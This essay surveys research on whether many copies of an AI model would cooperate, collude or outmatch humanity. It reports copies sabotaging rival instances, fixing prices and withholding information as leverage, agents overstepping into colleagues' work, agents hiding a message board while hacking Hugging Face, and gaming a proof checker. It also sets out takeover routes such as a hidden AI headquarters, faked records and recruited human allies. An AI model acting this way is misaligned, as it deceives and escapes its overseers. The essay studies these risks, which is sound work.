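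Language models disagree about this too. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single-round version of the game ten times in each setting. With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. When told that the players were 100% similar, six models always cooperated. GPT 5.4 mini still always defected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity but never at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and rarely the good of both players. Players who score points separately have a reason to think this way, so the experiment doesn't show that the models are selfish elsewhere. But this kind of cooperation depends on the players believing they are alike, and it was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

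Simple programs can do better because they can read one another's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. Nobody can yet read a large language model's weights and prove what it will do, so its copies cannot rely on this method.

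It is also unclear what "I" would refer to in an AI's goal. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI could coherently identify with a single instance, with the weights, or with the character it plays, and reports that different models tend to favor different options. If "I" meant the weights, a reward for any copy would count as a reward for all of them, so a selfish goal would unite the copies as well as an outcome goal would.

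Researchers disagree about whether to expect AIs to have goals tied to the individual instance or goals about the real world. Redwood Research expects many misaligned AIs either to care about themselves in particular or to be very unsure what they value, so one AI could not be confident that another shared its goals. Alex Meinke, replying to an argument that training favours goals tied to the instance, suggests that a model's early training on text may instead favour goals about the real world.

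### How instructions and experience divide copies

Copies that start with the same goals can still receive conflicting orders. Anthropic asked three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, but told each to use a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another instance's work.

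Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one instance forced the others out or the run didn't end within the four hours allowed. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In several of those, the instances held a contest over whose version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions. A firm might not want its agent to yield to a competitor's agent in this way.

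Experience can also change how an instance behaves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it was shown one previous round, but only 25% of the time when it was shown 80. Three other models almost always cooperated, regardless of how many rounds they were shown. Training matters at least as much. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Every copy of a model starts with that model's tendency to cooperate or defect. In another of Anthropic's experiments with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

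Copies with separate interests can also cooperate against everyone else. Anthropic put three to eight agents in charge of competing shops and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. An owner who makes AI workers compete to keep them honest could run into the same problem.

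### Copies that don't help one another

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested cooperation in conditions that should have made it easy. Ten agents running on the same model played 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could send information without penalty and kept their own copy. They were told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

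A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed and sending everything others asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, general ability did not predict how many tasks a model completed.

To distinguish unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. When every request received an automatic, truthful answer, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When the system made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Its private reasoning is consistent with deliberate withholding. In 39% of its recorded thoughts, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and it called one item "a great bargaining chip". The recorded thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude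 Sonnet 4 contained no such plans.

The method doesn't fully separate the two causes. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests for it. Unwillingness alone can't easily explain that drop, and the large number of automatic requests may have changed how the model behaved.

A small reward for sharing, worth a tenth of a task for each item sent, nearly tripled o3's output, though only to about half the maximum. Telling agents to send whatever others asked for raised output by 83%. These are models from 2025, and newer ones may be more helpful. But the experiment exposes a gap in the argument for loyal copies, because the agents withheld information even though they had nothing to gain by it. They seem to have had a habit of bargaining, which all ten shared because they ran on the same model.

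### Whose job is it?

Groups can also fail when each member leaves a problem for someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who see an emergency and don't act. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something very similar in teams of copies.

In the main test, nine AI agents running on the same model, a manager and eight programmers, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of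 them and discharging everyone else would already cost $1,445 per patient.

The teams of agents chose money more often than a single agent running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

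Each programmer in a team tended to stick to its own part of the job. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would miss sick patients, and less likely to fix it if they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the difference fell to four points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker for the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues also treat the single agent's balance between lives and money as the right one.

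Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work. Together, these steps brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent.

Responsibility gets harder to assign when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which every user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, four to 16 researchers had to share an overnight budget of AI tokens that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

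Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models instead overstepped, stopping or shrinking colleagues' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while those on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario.

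Some failures came from timing rather than motives. When agents arranged a shared meal or trip, a user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had already committed to an order before it read the message. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. The teams honoured the request in 46% of reruns with no changes, and in 73% when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

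In these comparisons, the single agent had the advantages of working for all the competing users instead of just one and having all the information in one place. The study can't fully separate the effects of these two advantages. Among teams that shared a token budget, adding a leader instructed to put the most valuable jobs first made teams of four and eight better than the single agent, but not teams of 16.

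None of these three studies tested people on the same work, so they do not show that copies cooperate worse than human colleagues. But they support Hanson's remark that matching values are not enough. Offices already use the remedies, such as naming someone responsible and requiring people to read their messages.

### Would any copy report the others?

The failures that make AI teams less useful might also make them less dangerous. Human conspiracies are hard to keep secret because any member can refuse to take part or tell the authorities. If each of 100 conspirators independently has a 2% chance of informing on the rest, the plot has a 13% chance of staying secret. But if 100 copies all make the same choice, with a 2% chance of informing, the plot has a 98% chance of staying secret.

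Bostrom makes a related point in a passage from *Superintelligence* that a reader quoted under Wei Dai's post. An AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe, so it could more easily pursue secret plans for a long time. Shulman applies the idea to a ruler who staffs an entire army, bureaucracy and police force with copies of one saved emulation, and keeps replacing them with fresh copies before their views can drift. Such a ruler would not have to worry, as tyrants do today, that soldiers will refuse to fire. Shulman notes that the force could defend a liberal constitution or impose a permanent tyranny.

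In one worrying real case earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, they used file names to create a hidden message board, shared methods of attack there, and justified continuing on the grounds that their peers were doing it. So far there is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the attack. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those most likely to object may never have known about it. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

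Other evidence suggests that copies can dissent. In Anthropic's conflict over programming languages, some instances refused to escalate, and some apologised and asked for a human to step in. Copies with selfish goals might also betray one another for a reward, so developers might be able to break up a plot by offering one. That would be harder if each copy expected the others to reason as it did and stay silent. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether even AIs with different goals might agree to share whatever power they gained.

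Whether copies would conspire depends largely on their training. Copies of a model with a firm habit of reporting wrongdoing would be very bad at conspiring, because the first copy to hear of a plot would probably expose it. But a habit that holds when a copy works alone may weaken in a group, as the sepsis teams' concern for patients did. A copy that notices a plot might decide that reporting it is another copy's job. Anderson recommends that developers always use a different model to monitor their agents, ideally one from a different family, so that the monitor is less likely to fail in the same way at the same time as the agents.

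## Whether many copies could outmatch organised humanity

A conspiracy among copies threatens humanity as a whole only if the copies can also win. They would have to outwork the people organised against them, stay on the same side, and turn work done on computers into control over money, machines and territory, all before anyone switched them off. The number of copies is the easiest part to estimate, but plausible estimates still differ by a factor of several hundred.

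### How many copies could run

The number of copies that can run at once is the available computing power divided by the computing power one copy uses, both measured in arithmetic operations per second. If a company's chips can do 10²⁰ operations a second and one copy needs 10¹⁴, the company can run a million copies.

Karnofsky had no human-level AI to measure when writing *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* in 2022, so he took rough figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036. By those figures, training it would take 10³⁰ operations, and running it would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The operations used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

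The number is so large because Karnofsky assumed that running a copy would take very little computing power compared with training it. Since then, developers have found that models do better when they reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computing from training to running. If each copy in the example needed 1,000 times as much computing power, the same chips would run only 300,000 copies for a year.

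The research group Epoch AI made a more recent estimate, based on OpenAI's existing output. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025, put that output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a model may use many more tokens than a person for the same work. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million.

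The figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks the model can do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. The figure is still more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million employees.

01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives almost the same number, 6.8 million, but for all the AI chips in the world combined. The similarity is a coincidence, because the post counts far fewer chips than Epoch AI does and leaves out the extra digital employees that could use the same chips at night, while those on a 40-hour week are off.

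Epoch AI's estimate measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The 7 million workers ran on about 480,000 H100 equivalents, or 14.6 workers per chip. To extend the estimate to more chips, the table applies that ratio to the chip counts for the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

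| Chips running the model | H100-equivalents | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| The chips OpenAI used to run models, 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million |
| All the chips OpenAI used, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 25 million |
| All the chips five leading labs used, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 89 million |
| Every AI chip in operation, end of 2025 | About 16 million | 230 million |

The last row is close to Karnofsky's 300 million, but it would require every AI chip in the world to run only copies of one model. The uncertainty also applies to this row, so the true figure could be anywhere from 13 million to 10 billion.

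### From a thousand copies to a hundred million

The number of copies can also grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a given sum of money buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies invest 2.5 times as much, and better methods triple what a given amount of computing power can do. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to 10. They also imagine a human-level AI so expensive that the whole world can run only 1,000 instances. With tenfold annual growth, there would be 10,000 after one year and 100 million after five.

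The number of instances after five years depends heavily on the growth rate. If investment stopped growing and costs fell fourfold a year, the 1,000 instances would become about a million, equal to half the staff of the world's largest employer. If the population grew 25-fold a year, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, there would be nearly 10 billion, more than the number of people alive.

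Recent growth supports a rate of ten or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. But Epoch AI doubts that the leading labs can keep expanding this fast for long. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's output. Once the leading labs are using most of the world's AI chips, they could quadruple their computing power every year only if that spending more than doubled every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

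The illustration also assumes that everyone keeps running the same model. In practice, developers use much of their new computing power to train better models, which may cost more to run. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research, including training, and serving users.

### Speed is a separate advantage

The *Compute Forecast* accompanies AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed.

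A million copies at that speed do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed. Both groups would take the same time to read 50 million separate documents. But if a plan takes ten years of thought in which each step depends on the last, the fast copies can finish it in about ten weeks, while the slow ones still need ten years. Fast copies would also have an advantage in a crisis, because a government that took one day to agree on a response would give them the equivalent of 50 days to prepare for it.

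Estimates of the number of digital workers already account for speed, because they measure total work. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million could mean 7 million copies working at human speed or 140,000 working at 50 times human speed. Multiplying the 7 million by 50 would count speed twice.

Amodei warns that the response time of the physical world may hold fast AI back. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years of thinking and one year of experiments that nobody can speed up. People would need 11 years to develop it. Copies that think 50 times as fast would need 1.2 years, so they would finish only about nine times as fast.

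### The case that ordinary copies are enough

Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most people would find this alarming even if none of the attackers was a genius or could come to Earth.

*The IABIED statement is not literally true* develops a similar idea in more detail. It starts with billions of emulations of the author's friends, who are clever and work well in large teams, running at 100 times human speed. These emulations could plausibly make centuries of scientific progress within years and win most contests of wits against humanity. The essay then replaces them with AI systems of similar ability and character. One such system couldn't take over the world, or even get past a large company's security, but billions of them would form an "AI Collective"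 that would probably soon surpass humanity economically, scientifically and militarily.

This would take far more hardware than exists. Even a billion copies running at 100 times human speed would do the thinking of 100 billion people, more than 400 times the 230 million in the table. Growth of tenfold a year would close that gap in less than three years, and fourfold growth would close it in a little over four years. The copies would also have to be as able as the author's friends in every kind of work, which Epoch AI's digital workers were not.

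The essay uses the AI Collective to argue against a prediction of doom. It argues that if the copies were as decent as the author's friends, they would probably not kill everyone, especially if they took precautions against their values drifting. They could switch off each instance after 20 years of experience, keep most of the population under one year old, and have young instances watch the older ones. At 100 times human speed, 20 years of experience take 73 days and one year takes less than four days. In the comments, the author agrees that relying on such a collective would be "deeply irresponsible", and claims only that the chance of disaster would be no more than 90%. One commenter objects that a civilisation of copies could go wrong in ways that no single copy would, for example by building a more powerful AI that was unsafe.

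Genewein and colleagues treat groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Even if individual models stopped improving at about human level, companies could keep adding instances. Some groups might become "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, with aims that none of their members has. Others might work like markets, in which agents buy services from one another and use prices to coordinate their work. Copies might also need fewer managers than people do, because an AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee.

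The owner of such a workforce could also expand it when needed. The 18-fold rise in chip research since 1971 took decades, but Genewein and colleagues think a developer could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by diverting chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

Genewein and colleagues think that large enough groups of human-level AI would probably be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", meaning they could do more work than any human organisation. They are less sure that such groups could solve problems too hard for any one member. Today's AI groups benefit mostly from working in parallel, with diminishing returns, rather than from specialising. Genewein and colleagues also assume that developers will succeed in making AI safe, so they assess what copies could do, not whether the copies would attack anyone.

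### Eight billion people

People still outnumber the copies, since about 5 billion people are of working age, more than 20 times the table's largest figure. But most of them are growing food, driving lorries or doing other work, and could not switch to computer security within a week, whereas a million copies of a model that is good at it could all start on the same day. In a contest over computer networks, it is therefore more useful to compare the copies with the people who work in computer security, and Karnofsky thinks copies could greatly outnumber them. AI research is similar. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs employ around 10,000 people, so 7 million digital workers would outnumber them 700 to one.

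People also wouldn't all be on the same side. Governments that distrust each other might hope to use the copies against one another. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to recruit human allies through deception, threats and sincere promises, such as better treatment once the AIs are in charge.

However, humanity could defend itself without all eight billion people agreeing. A few hundred people who run data centres and power stations could shut down an enormous number of copies. Lack of unity also offers some protection, because no single government's surrender would end the contest. An attacker would have to defeat or deceive many separate armies, companies and officials, and any of them might raise the alarm.

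### Weapons that take a society

Grace offers a better reason for doubting that AI would soon overpower humanity. She argues that if a hundred thousand people sometimes work together for a few years to make fantastic new weapons, we should not expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to make even better ones. She calls that expectation "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

This is a strong reply to stories in which a single program invents a superweapon in an afternoon. It is much weaker against many copies, since 100,000 digital workers are under 2% of the 7 million that OpenAI could already deploy. At Epoch AI's ratio, running them would take fewer than 7,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.04% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. Grace accepts that AI systems that were together more capable than a large number of people could make great progress.

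Running as many AI copies as the Manhattan Project had workers would not be enough to reproduce the project. Most of its workers built and ran enormous plants, and copies could do only desk work. Copies would also need the uranium, sites and electricity, which the original project had because a government at war gave its leaders almost anything they asked for.

### Permission to act

Grace argues that people's power depends heavily on their place in society, including whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect them. People may choose not to give AI systems the same rights. An AI that earns money for a company normally receives no wages, so the profit goes to the company's owners and the AI has nothing to spend on its own plans. People might also avoid giving AI important jobs because nobody can yet check what it values. If a person with good software does the job almost as well as an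 AI, an employer may reasonably prefer the person.

These obstacles would slow down a large population of copies as well as a single one. But companies have a reason to give agents accounts and permissions, because agents are not much use without them. Genewein and colleagues point out that human feedback is slow and expensive, which pushes companies to let AI systems act with less of it.

Small permissions also add up across many copies. Suppose a company gives each of 10,000 copies access to a different customer's records. No single copy can see much, but if they share an aim and can communicate, together they have the access of a very senior employee. Grace mentions an AI that writes advertisements and sneaks in material that furthers its own goals. One such advertisement would hardly matter, but millions pushing readers in the same direction might.

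A lack of legal rights does not limit a copy that is willing to break the law, because it could persuade a person to sign a lease or open a bank account in their own name. People could make this harder by checking who is really behind a purchase of computing power, as banks do with large payments.

### People with AI tools

Grace also objects to comparing AI with people who have no AI. An AI artist in 2022 would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 who used image-making software. If every new ability also becomes available as a tool, AI systems that pursue their own goals may never get far ahead of people.

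Grace concedes that such agents would keep some advantages. Some abilities may not be available as tools, and an agent can keep the final goal in mind at every step. An agent also doesn't have to stop to operate a tool, which saves the most time on small, fast tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic, for example, saves time in a supermarket but has no great advantage over a person with a calculator when choosing a mortgage. She therefore expects agents to have only a small advantage on large, important tasks.

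Many fast copies can do even a large task too quickly for a person to follow. AI 2027 forecasts copies that each think 500 words a second, or 30,000 a minute. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need two hours to check one minute of one copy's reasoning. A manager in charge of 1,000 copies could keep that speed only by relying on summaries or having other copies do the checking, and either way would have to trust the copies.

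People can also use copies for defence. Grace imagines "incredible virtual prosecutors" facing equally incredible virtual defence attorneys, so that nothing changes. If a thousand companies and governments run copies, an attacker's copies would face everyone else's. Karnofsky finds this reassuring only if the AIs don't side with each other. If the AIs' goals all differ from humans' goals and the AIs are willing to cooperate, having many owners doesn't help.

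### Who controls the chips

Each running copy of an AI needs a chip and electricity. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so other companies could switch off most copies of their models. It would also be impossible to hide the whole population of copies, because of the power it uses. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice as much as New York City.

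A small part of that population would be much easier to hide. OpenAI's data centres used 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, the chips for 100,000 digital workers would draw about 7.5 megawatts, as much as 6,000 American homes, and could fit in one ordinary building. But at the low end of Epoch AI's range, the same workforce would need 120,000 chips and 130 megawatts, and the purpose of that much power would be much harder to hide from an electricity company.

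In Karnofsky's account, hostile copies would need at least one "AI headquarters", where they could run servers and factories without people shutting them down. Human allies could rent it for them, or the copies could stay on a company's own servers and fake records to appear to be earning money for the company while they worked on their own plans. The copies would then make money, buy more chips and develop weapons until governments hesitated to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

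Karnofsky calls this story speculative, and much could go wrong. An ally could confess, a bank could trace a payment, or a chip seller could ask why a new company with no customers needed 7,000 processors. But the copies could try again after a failed attempt, unless people responded by shutting them all down.

Deliberately running very few copies would not remove the danger. Karnofsky borrows Shulman's description of such a world as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If plenty of computing power were for hire, a single escaped AI could rent some, make copies of itself, earn money with them and rent more. Someone who stole the AI's weights could start the same process.

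Physical work may be a longer-lasting obstacle. For now, people do almost all the work of replacing failed chips, repairing cooling pumps and delivering fuel to power stations. Copies that destroyed human civilisation before they had robots to do these jobs would soon lose electricity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that physical research will have advanced less than digital research by 2030, but also that there will be strong incentives to remove that bottleneck. To save money, companies want robots that can maintain a data centre, and each one they install would make the copies less dependent on people.

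Switching copies off also becomes harder as people rely on them more. A government could shut down every data centre today, though at great expense. If copies ran the payment systems, hospital records and electricity grid, a shutdown would disrupt all of them, so the government would have to be very sure of the threat before it acted, and hostile copies would try to create doubt.

### When the defenders share the fault

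Most of these answers depend on people being able to trust the copies that work for them. Suppose an attacker controls 30 million copies and the defenders have 70 million of equal ability. If half of the defenders' copies have the same fault as the attacker's and change sides, the attacker will have 65 million copies and the defenders 35 million. Even if the faulty copies didn't change sides, they would do a lot of damage just by failing to report what they noticed. Karnofsky thinks hostile AIs would be especially likely to win if most of the AIs that people were using for help joined them.

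Many copies are more likely to outmatch organised humanity if a few models do most of the work. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considered a future with one to five AI companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. He said that "there's basically 10 minds" that decide almost everything in that future. A thousand governments and firms could each believe that they had their own loyal staff, when all of them were using copies of the same ten or so models.

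An attacker could also create a shared fault. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* considers a jailbreak, a message that makes a model ignore its rules, that works on every copy in the AI Collective. It suggests that each copy install slightly different filters and have software reword incoming messages, so that the same words would not reach every copy. That might stop an attack that depends on exact wording, but it would be much less effective against a persuasive false argument, which survives rewording.

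Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which cheating spread through a group of agents proving mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems got hard, one agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon learned of the bug and began to cheat in the same way. But some agents objected without being told to. They pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the experiment believe that the objectors could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human.
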